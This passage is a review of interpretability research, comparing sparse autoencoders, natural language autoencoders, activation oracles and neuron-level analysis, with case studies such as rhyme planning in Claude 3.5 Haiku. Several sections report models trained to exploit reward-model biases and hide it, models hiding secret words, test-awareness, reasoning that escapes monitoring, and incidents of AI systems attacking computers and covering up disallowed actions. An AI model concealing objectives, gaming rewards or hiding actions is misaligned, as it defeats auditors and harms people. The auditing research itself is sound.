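But NLA explanations can contain false claims. One explanation for the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. When the team checked claims against the original texts, broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The team therefore focuses on an explanation's themes rather than its details, and looks for independent evidence before trusting it.

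### The hidden-objective game again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the auditing game with the hidden objective, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had been trained on invented research describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. It had then learned to exploit 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model. To win, the agent had to establish that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon, so finding an individual bias such as the preference for chocolate was not enough.

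According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA won 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Those without an NLA won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any configuration. They had latents for individual biases but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented research, the search alone worked well and adding an NLA did not help further.

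This is a clear win over SAEs, although an auditor that fails about six times in seven is a weak safeguard. The team trained both tools on generic text, which put the SAE at a disadvantage. In Anthropic's earlier version of the game, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the audited model's own data, including the invented research. A company auditing its own model has that data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such an SAE is mostly a complicated way to search the data, and that it would miss ideas that are rare there.

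The NLA had its own advantage because both halves started as copies of the audited model, so their weights already held some knowledge of the invented research. When an explanation named the fictitious study, the name could have come from the verbaliser's weights and not from the activation. An auditor may not mind, since the audited model has the same knowledge, but the explanation then doesn't show what the model represented at that token. The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models.

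### Identifying without explaining

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld made a more basic objection in October 2026. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards a description for enabling the reconstructor to recover the activation.
2. To do that, the description has to pick out the right activation. It doesn't have to be true of what the activation does in the model.
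3. A good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that the explanation is correct.

In their example, the explanation is that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, someone could delete the second half without making the reconstruction worse, and a false account of the model's purpose could score as well as a true one.

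The first two steps are right, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say much the same about their objective. The third is a little too strong, because they found that deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. But the effect was noisy, and the claims they tested were about the text the model had read. As Šekrst and Geld point out, nobody tested claims about what the model was thinking, which are the ones auditors care about.

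*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes the worry more concrete with an experiment on artificial data, in which the researchers knew exactly what each activation contained. Verbalisers and reconstructors that were trained together consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in their own NLAs by paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French, and the reconstructions were barely worse. This rules out codes that depend on exact wording, but the test would not catch a false statement used as a signal. For example, an explanation might falsely mention a particular king to signal Korean history in general, and a paraphrase or translation would still mention him.

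The objection matters most when researchers test whether a model suspects it is being tested. Among transcripts where Claude Opus 4.6 had voiced no suspicion, Anthropic found signs of it in the NLA explanations for 16% of those from a test about destructive coding, but for less than 1% of real conversations. The signs generally became less frequent when the team made test prompts more realistic, and they rose and fell as expected when the team steered the model. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model might only be representing how artificial a prompt is, and that this representation would change in the same way even if the model had no belief about being tested.

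That point is fair, but it also applies to SAEs. A latent named "fake or suspicious content" might also track artificiality, and Šekrst and Geld themselves note that the usual tests of a latent's label can't distinguish what the latent does from something that merely correlates with it. But a latent stays the same from one text to the next, so researchers can keep testing one hypothesis about it, whereas an NLA writes a new explanation, with new claims, for every activation.

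### Activation oracles and differences between models

Activation oracles, which Adam Karvonen and others introduced in December 2025, answer questions about an activation instead of describing it unprompted. Their training is supervised but doesn't require labels for the concept an auditor is looking for. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lists three kinds of training task: answering questions about a system prompt that the oracle can't see, answering yes-or-no classification questions, and predicting the tokens just before or after the activation. The source text supplies the answer in each case. Researchers hope that an oracle trained this way will also answer questions whose answers nobody knows.

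Someone still has to think of the question, and the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording of the questions changed the scores by up to ten points. When asked why a model had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. These oracles were trained on narrow data, so others may do better. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a describer trained on preferences between descriptions made up patient names far less often than models trained on questions and answers.

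NLAs can also compare two versions of a model, and comparisons of this kind were the most productive use of SAEs in published audits. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had an NLA describe the difference, which revealed the word for most of the models. The NLA did not need retraining for each lightly fine-tuned version, though its reconstructions became noticeably worse for the largest model.

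### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

A block of neurons adds a sum to the residual stream:

$$m=\sum_i a_i\,w_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is a fixed direction. The sum $m$ has the same form as an SAE's decoder, except that the model itself learned the directions. Earlier comparisons of SAEs with "neurons" often used the entries of $m$, each of which mixes contributions from all the block's neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the individual activations $a_i$ instead.

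They looked for the smallest set of units with which Llama-3.1-8B could still make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The athlete that the managers like". They set every other unit to its average value and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m_C-m_\varnothing}{m_M-m_\varnothing}$$

Here $m$ now stands for how strongly the model prefers the right verb form when it runs with the chosen circuit alone ($C$), in full ($M$) or with no units ($\varnothing$). If the full model prefers the right verb by 4.0, the circuit by 3.8 and the empty model by 0, faithfulness is 0.95.

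Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries of the sum, but somewhat larger than those made of SAE latents. A better way of estimating each unit's influence closed the remaining gap, and about 200 neurons then gave almost perfect results. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, so the circuit needs no part to represent what a dictionary missed.

The sentences came from four simple templates, and a small circuit is not necessarily readable. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. There, Arora and colleagues did find small groups of neurons that handled steps such as going from the city to the state, and steering those groups changed the answer.

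### The dispute over superposition

If neurons are readable after all, the original reason for training SAEs is in doubt. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. That evidence included a circuit he and Olah published in 2020, in which an image model's car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks that nothing later in the network uses that combination.

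He also retrained the image model InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design but the same size and training data. Nearly all the neurons in its last layer, which had been notoriously hard to interpret, became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, whereas superposition would lead one to expect it to mix cars with something unrelated. He explains most of the remaining mixtures as neurons that expanded from detecting one pattern to detecting related ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

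Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that about another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, the median neuron in Bricken's small model scored 0 for interpretability. Cammarata calls his essay informal and a working hypothesis, and says the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing.

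*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, reports measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge using these descriptions was 95% accurate at telling passages that activated a neuron from random text. Replacing a neuron's activations with values predicted from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

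Random text is an easy baseline to beat, and the 73% figure applies only where the neuron is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons combine unrelated concepts.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons in total, to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The reply presents this as an objection to Goodfire's conclusion, not as a defence of SAEs, but the result does suggest such a defence. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so SAEs with 100 active latents at each layer would use only 6,200 latents per token. The SAEs would probably damage the predictions much more, but 286,000 neurons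 are also too many for anyone to read.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different issue. Interpretability was meant to help people anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, so the prompts on which researchers judge neurons to be clean matter a great deal.

Even if each neuron in a language model had a single, readable meaning, I think concepts could still be in superposition in the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons that write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so their directions can't all be at right angles. Goodfire's case is therefore stronger against SAEs trained on neurons, like Bricken's in 2023, than against the many SAEs trained on the residual stream.

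### What a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases it promoted the token "John", which did not appear in the neuron's automated description.

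This makes the neuron much easier to understand, but the finding is limited. A neuron that means "John" is little help to someone who wants to know whether a model's computation involves hacking. A neuron can have one consistent effect and still be active in unrelated contexts.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

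*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports the practical results. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without labelled examples, using a Claude agent or a simple search to go through the neurons' descriptions, the texts that activate them and their effects on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labels, which repeats the main result for SAEs. In steering, the neurons did about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

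### How the methods compare

| Method | Training needed | How explanations go wrong | List of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | A small network for each layer, plus descriptions | The description doesn't fit the latent | Finite, with gaps |
| NLA | Two full language models | The text contains invented details or reasoning | None |
| Activation oracle | A light fine-tune of one language model | The answer follows the question's lead | None |
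| Neurons | None, apart from descriptions | The description fits only strong activations | Every neuron, but not every concept |

NLAs require by far the most compute. For a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, the joint training alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. The NLA also generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An SAE can run on far more text, which makes it better suited to monitoring. But using neurons takes even less compute than an SAE, because the model computes them anyway.

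SAEs and neurons are also easier to check. A researcher can switch off a latent or a neuron, see what changes, and repeat the test on new texts. Testing neurons involves no approximation of the model. An NLA's claims about the text are easy to check against the text, but its claims about the model's reasoning need a separate experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger of a planted backdoor. An SAE or a probe might find that trigger where an NLA would not.

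Neither NLAs nor oracles produce a list of what a model represents, so they can't replace SAEs in the plan for enumerative safety. A list of neurons comes closer because it covers everything the blocks of neurons do. But it omits the attention heads, and the neurons' descriptions are unreliable for weak activations. Demand for such a list has also fallen. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable components, but over the past year had moved substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

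## The argument that sparse autoencoders are basic science

Anthropic's old aim of fully reverse-engineering models was as much scientific as practical, and it suggests a defence of SAEs that does not depend on benchmark results. The argument is that understanding how models represent things and compute with them is valuable even before anyone knows how to use it, and that SAEs provide some of that understanding. Benchmarks for steering or detecting harmful requests measure something else, so it is too early to judge SAEs by them.

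Different people have defended different parts of this argument, and someone can think basic science is worth doing while doubting that SAEs are a good way to do it.

### Understanding before usefulness

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) makes the fullest case for the first premise. Leo Gao, who led the work on OpenAI's SAE with 16 million latents, wants researchers to aim at fully understanding how neural networks work. He thinks this would help them choose between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, for instance when they suspect a model is scheming. He compares it to fixing a computer program, where a programmer who prints a few values at a time learns little from each run, but one who opens a debugger may notice many wrong assumptions at once.

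His other reason is that future AI systems will probably look very different from current ones. People who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working than people who only know that it passed its tests, who may not find out until it fails.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, gives several examples of such research proving useful later, including a 2013 method for visualising image models that led to a record-breaking classifier. Another is the discovery of induction heads, components that continue a repeated pattern, which later helped researchers design better versions of a rival type of language model. The essay selects successes, though, and these examples made models more capable, which doesn't necessarily make them safer.

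Even critics of SAEs accept that research can take years to become useful. Kantamneni and Engels, who ran the probing study on 113 data sets, conceded that this was true of many great scientific advances and that some future form of SAE might yet prove useful. They thought it reasonable for people with a promising idea to keep working on it, but they wanted to keep that hope separate from the belief that current SAEs are great. They are right to, because the need for more time is a reason to keep funding the research but doesn't show that the current tools work.

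One commenter on Gao's post called full human understanding of an AI system unattainable, because being certain of any answer about the system requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in it makes the answer wrong. Approximate arguments have problems too, since other parts of a network can compensate when a researcher switches one component off. And if approximate answers are enough, the commenter saw little reason to call the project ambitious. Another commenter replied that less ambitious methods are limited because once they find a warning signal, developers optimise against it, which rewards the model for hiding whatever set it off. If developers understood the cause, they could correct it directly.

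Gao hardly mentions SAEs, and none of this is specific to them. His own evidence of progress is a method for training new, small models whose circuits are simple from the start. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, of 64 channels each, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He names Anthropic's circuit tracing as another approach, which gives up some rigour to work on large models. That research provides the best evidence for the second premise.

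### A rhyme chosen in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial Anthropic model. They trained a transcoder with 30 million latents to stand in for all its blocks of neurons. For a given prompt, they traced which latents influenced which others, through to the next word, and drew the result as an attribution graph. The graph describes the stand-in, so they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself.

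In their best-known example, Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" by ending the second with "rabbit". The researchers found latents for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, writing word by word and choosing a rhyme only when it needed one.

They then interfered with the plan. When they suppressed the "rabbit" latents, Haiku ended the line with "habit" and changed the middle of the line to lead up to it. Next they suppressed both candidates and amplified a latent for "green", trying this at one token at a time. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. When they injected either "rabbit" or "green" at that point in a random sample of 25 other poems, Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time.

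The addition result is less charming but perhaps more informative. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, some latents estimate the size of the answer while others work out its last digit. The first group arrives at roughly 92. The second contains what amounts to a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Put together, the two conditions on the answer $n$ are approximately

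$$|n-92|<5 \quad\text{and}\quad n\equiv 6+9 \pmod{10}$$

and only 95 satisfies both. Asked how it had got there, Haiku described the method that children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The graph showed no sign of that method. Someone who relied on the model's own account would have been wrong about how it adds.

The latent for "6 plus 9" was also active in text that does not look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this latent with the one for "9 plus 9", Haiku predicted 1998. That result would be hard to explain if "6 plus 9" were merely a label that happened to fit some sums.

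Lindsey and colleagues make clear that these are selected cases. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found latents for a planned word in only about half of the poems. Some of their checks are also weaker than they look, because the editing technique holds the early layers at values the researchers chose, so changes there automatically agree with the graph. The team therefore gave most weight to the effects on Haiku's output, which the technique does not force to agree with the graph.

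The tool was a transcoder rather than an SAE. An SAE trained on the activations at the line break might well have had a latent for "rabbit", but it would not by itself have shown how the rhyme sound led to that latent, or how the latent led to the word. People who defend transcoders and SAEs as one family can cite the result, but it is weaker evidence for the value of the many SAEs that only describe activations at a single point.

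### Whether other models plan

Other researchers have since tested the rhyme finding in other models, with mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares language models and describes planning circuits similar to those in Haiku. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if the same representation causes both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, they represent "accountant" early enough to write "an" before it, and removing that representation changes what they write. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large models seldom plan far ahead.

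In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied three families of open models at more than ten sizes. They used linear probes and activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. The probes could detect the upcoming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But patching showed that only the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 relied on that information.

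So it's uncertain how widely the discovery applies, which is normal for a young scientific result. The discovery also illustrates Olah's point that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. It gives the second premise mixed support. The transcoder led Lindsey's team to something they hadn't expected, but once they had described it, Ma and Rui could test it without a dictionary.

### What a random network can explain

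Most findings about latents rest on much less evidence than the rhyme finding, often just a name and a score from automated interpretation. To test how much such evidence shows, Heap and others randomised the model under study, and Korznikov and others randomised parts of the SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss both studies in their survey.

An SAE can find readable latents even in a model that has learned nothing. Suppose an untrained network gives each token a random list of numbers and then transforms it with random weights. The word "bank" still produces a similar pattern whenever it appears, because the input is the same each time. An SAE can learn a latent for that pattern, and a language model can correctly describe the latent as "the word bank". The description will predict the latent's activity on new text, but we learn nothing from it about how a trained model works.

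Heap and others found that SAEs got similar aggregate scores on random and trained models in several of the settings they tested. Lamsiyah and colleagues write that these measures do not necessarily distinguish computations a model has learned from structure present without training. Researchers can also randomise part of the SAE to test whether the score depends on the SAE's own training. If an SAE with random parts scores as well as a fully trained one, the score is not evidence that training found the right directions.

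This is a serious problem for anyone who supports the second premise with interpretability scores, but it doesn't apply to the rhyme experiments in the same way. An untrained network can't write a couplet or rewrite one to suit a new ending, so the structure of the input can't explain why planting "green" at the line break changes the line. It would still be useful to know how often interventions work equally well with a partly random dictionary.

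### Four meanings of success

The survey separates four outcomes that people often treat as one, so it doesn't give a single verdict on SAEs. The right-hand column applies the four outcomes to the latents for "rabbit".

| Outcome | What it requires | In the rhyme example |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverability | The method finds the structure that is there, where someone can specify it | Nobody knows Haiku's true concepts, so nobody can check |
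| Semantic interpretability | The description makes predictions that set the latent apart from others | The latents respond to rabbits in new texts, and not to hares or hats |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation identifies a computation the original model uses | Haiku normally relies on them to choose and prepare the rhyme |
| Behavioural utility | The latent helps with a stated task without too much harm elsewhere | They control the ending better than a simple instruction would |

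Lamsiyah and colleagues note that these outcomes can agree, but that their definitions don't require it. A latent may predict whether a text is positive, or help someone make a model's answers more positive, even if the model doesn't use it to judge sentiment. Conversely, if a model has two routes to the same answer, switching off a latent it uses on one of them may change nothing.

Recoverability is the hardest of the four to establish for a real model, and it can depend on settings that look harmless. In one artificial experiment from the survey, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of 128 known concepts when it kept 20 latents per input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50. Researchers who study a language model have no list of its true concepts to check against, so they could miss such a drop.

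The basic-science argument is mainly about faithfulness. The survey counts a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence for a mechanism. Its criteria for stronger evidence include meaningful alternatives, controls for reconstruction error and tests of other possible routes. The rhyme result falls between moderate and strong by this standard, since the team swapped in different words and tried different positions. A latent with only a name and a good score has not been tested this way.

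Cammarata accepts the first premise but rejects the second. He contrasts researchers who study the network's own neurons and circuits and run experiments on them with researchers who start from a list of features they assume must exist, design ever more elaborate ways of extracting them, and usually ignore the original network. If he is right that neurons are already readable, studying a network through an SAE adds an unnecessary approximation. The criticism is less fair to Lindsey's team, who checked their findings in the original model.

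### Judging methods by tasks

The third premise is that the tasks on which SAEs lost are the wrong test. Lindsey and colleagues, including Olah, believe instead that qualitative investigations are "ultimately the best judge of a method's value", just as discoveries show that a microscope is useful. They call interpretability a field still looking for the right abstractions, and point out that descriptive work preceded many conceptual breakthroughs in biology. Olah had written in 2023 that his group was laying foundations, though he also thought it important to remember what the foundations were for.

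The survey gives one good argument for the premise. Some researchers use SAEs to strengthen the signal for a particular language so a model answers in it. Others use them to remove the same kind of signal from embeddings so a search in one language finds documents in another. Knowing which language a text is in helps with the first task and hinders the second, so a score on either is weak evidence of how well the SAE has described the model.

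*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) presents the opposing case. In it, the DeepMind team that had deprioritised SAEs explained its wider change of approach. The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety and looks for a proxy task, which is something researchers can measure today as evidence of progress towards that goal. Its main example of what to avoid was its own work on SAEs. The team had wanted a readable description of any activation, and spent months lowering reconstruction error at a given sparsity. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody could say what a slightly smaller error meant. In hindsight, the team had learned little about whether such a description was achievable.

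The team learned more from proxy tasks such as detecting harmful requests. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after publication, Nanda said these tasks had shown that SAEs were "actually pretty great" for forming hypotheses but sometimes lost to "dumb things" such as linear probes.

He overstated his case when he said that ambitious reverse engineering had been basically useless for making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less suspicious of tests, because suppressing SAE latents also reduced its suspicion. But the audit of the model does support his narrower point that a simple difference between prompts was enough to reduce it.

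The team accepted that the most important insights might come from undirected exploration, and its members disagreed about how much of it the field needs. But they thought researchers already explored this way more than was useful, because researchers enjoy it. Their compromise is to explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that shows whether the insight is real. A commenter thought this way of thinking would drive people away from important discoveries, and asked what would have happened if Newton or Darwin had pursued only plans they expected to work within ten years. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps.

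Lindsey took a position between the two. Nanda and colleagues report that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not very helpful during the research, and that he is wary of focusing on them too much. They consider his team unusually good at exploratory work, which they say may justify looser rules than they would recommend to others.

### What would count against the argument

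If proponents can always ask for more time, their defence needs some result that would make them give it up. The pragmatists' definition of a task is broad enough to include such tests. They count a falsifiable prediction about a model as a proxy task, as long as understanding the phenomenon serves the larger goal. The rhyme experiments would qualify, since the team could have planted "green" and seen no effect. This considerably weakens the third premise, because even if SAEs don't have to compete with probes, they still have to pass tests as basic science.

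Gao proposes two measures that suit the ambitious programme. The first checks whether the model still works when its real activations are replaced with values predicted from written explanations of when each unit is active. The second checks whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, with strict controls on everything outside it. Gao admits that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest versions of such measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. He takes the zero scores as a sign that there is plenty of room for progress. They also mean that nobody can yet say SAEs succeed as basic science and have merely been unlucky in their practical tests.

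The evidence needed depends on the claim. The claim that Haiku plans its rhymes would be refuted if suppressing the planned word made no difference to what Haiku writes. Ma and Rui found roughly this in most of the models they patched. The claim that SAE latents are the units in which models compute is challenged by the readable latents found in random networks and by how little two training runs agree. The weakest claim, that SAEs and transcoders sometimes lead researchers to mechanisms they had not thought of, is the easiest to defend, and the discovery of rhyme planning supports it well. Refuting it would require showing that people make such discoveries just as often, and with as little effort, without a dictionary. Neurons and natural language autoencoders are now serious candidates for that comparison.

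### Anthropic's priorities at the end of 2026

The laboratory that did most to establish the scientific case has moved closer to the pragmatists. In his December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that his team now gives more weight to safety work with near-term effects, partly because models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, researchers will need to examine their activations to monitor it.

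The other pressure comes from incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions that were not allowed. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" or what in the situation prompted its behaviour, and Lindsey regards these as natural questions for interpretability. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model does not state and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

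These reasons are about the need to see inside models. They don't favour any particular tool, and they don't count against SAEs. The team still does basic science. It studies model cognition and how training generalises, and it has started new work that describes cognition at different levels of abstraction.

The Jacobian lens, a newer tool that Anthropic improved in October 2026, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers without using a dictionary. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages many of these tables into a single linear map for each layer. In the improved version, researchers first sort the activations into clusters and learn a weight for each one, which mostly serves to discard the clusters that produce poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, this version brought out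 the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did.
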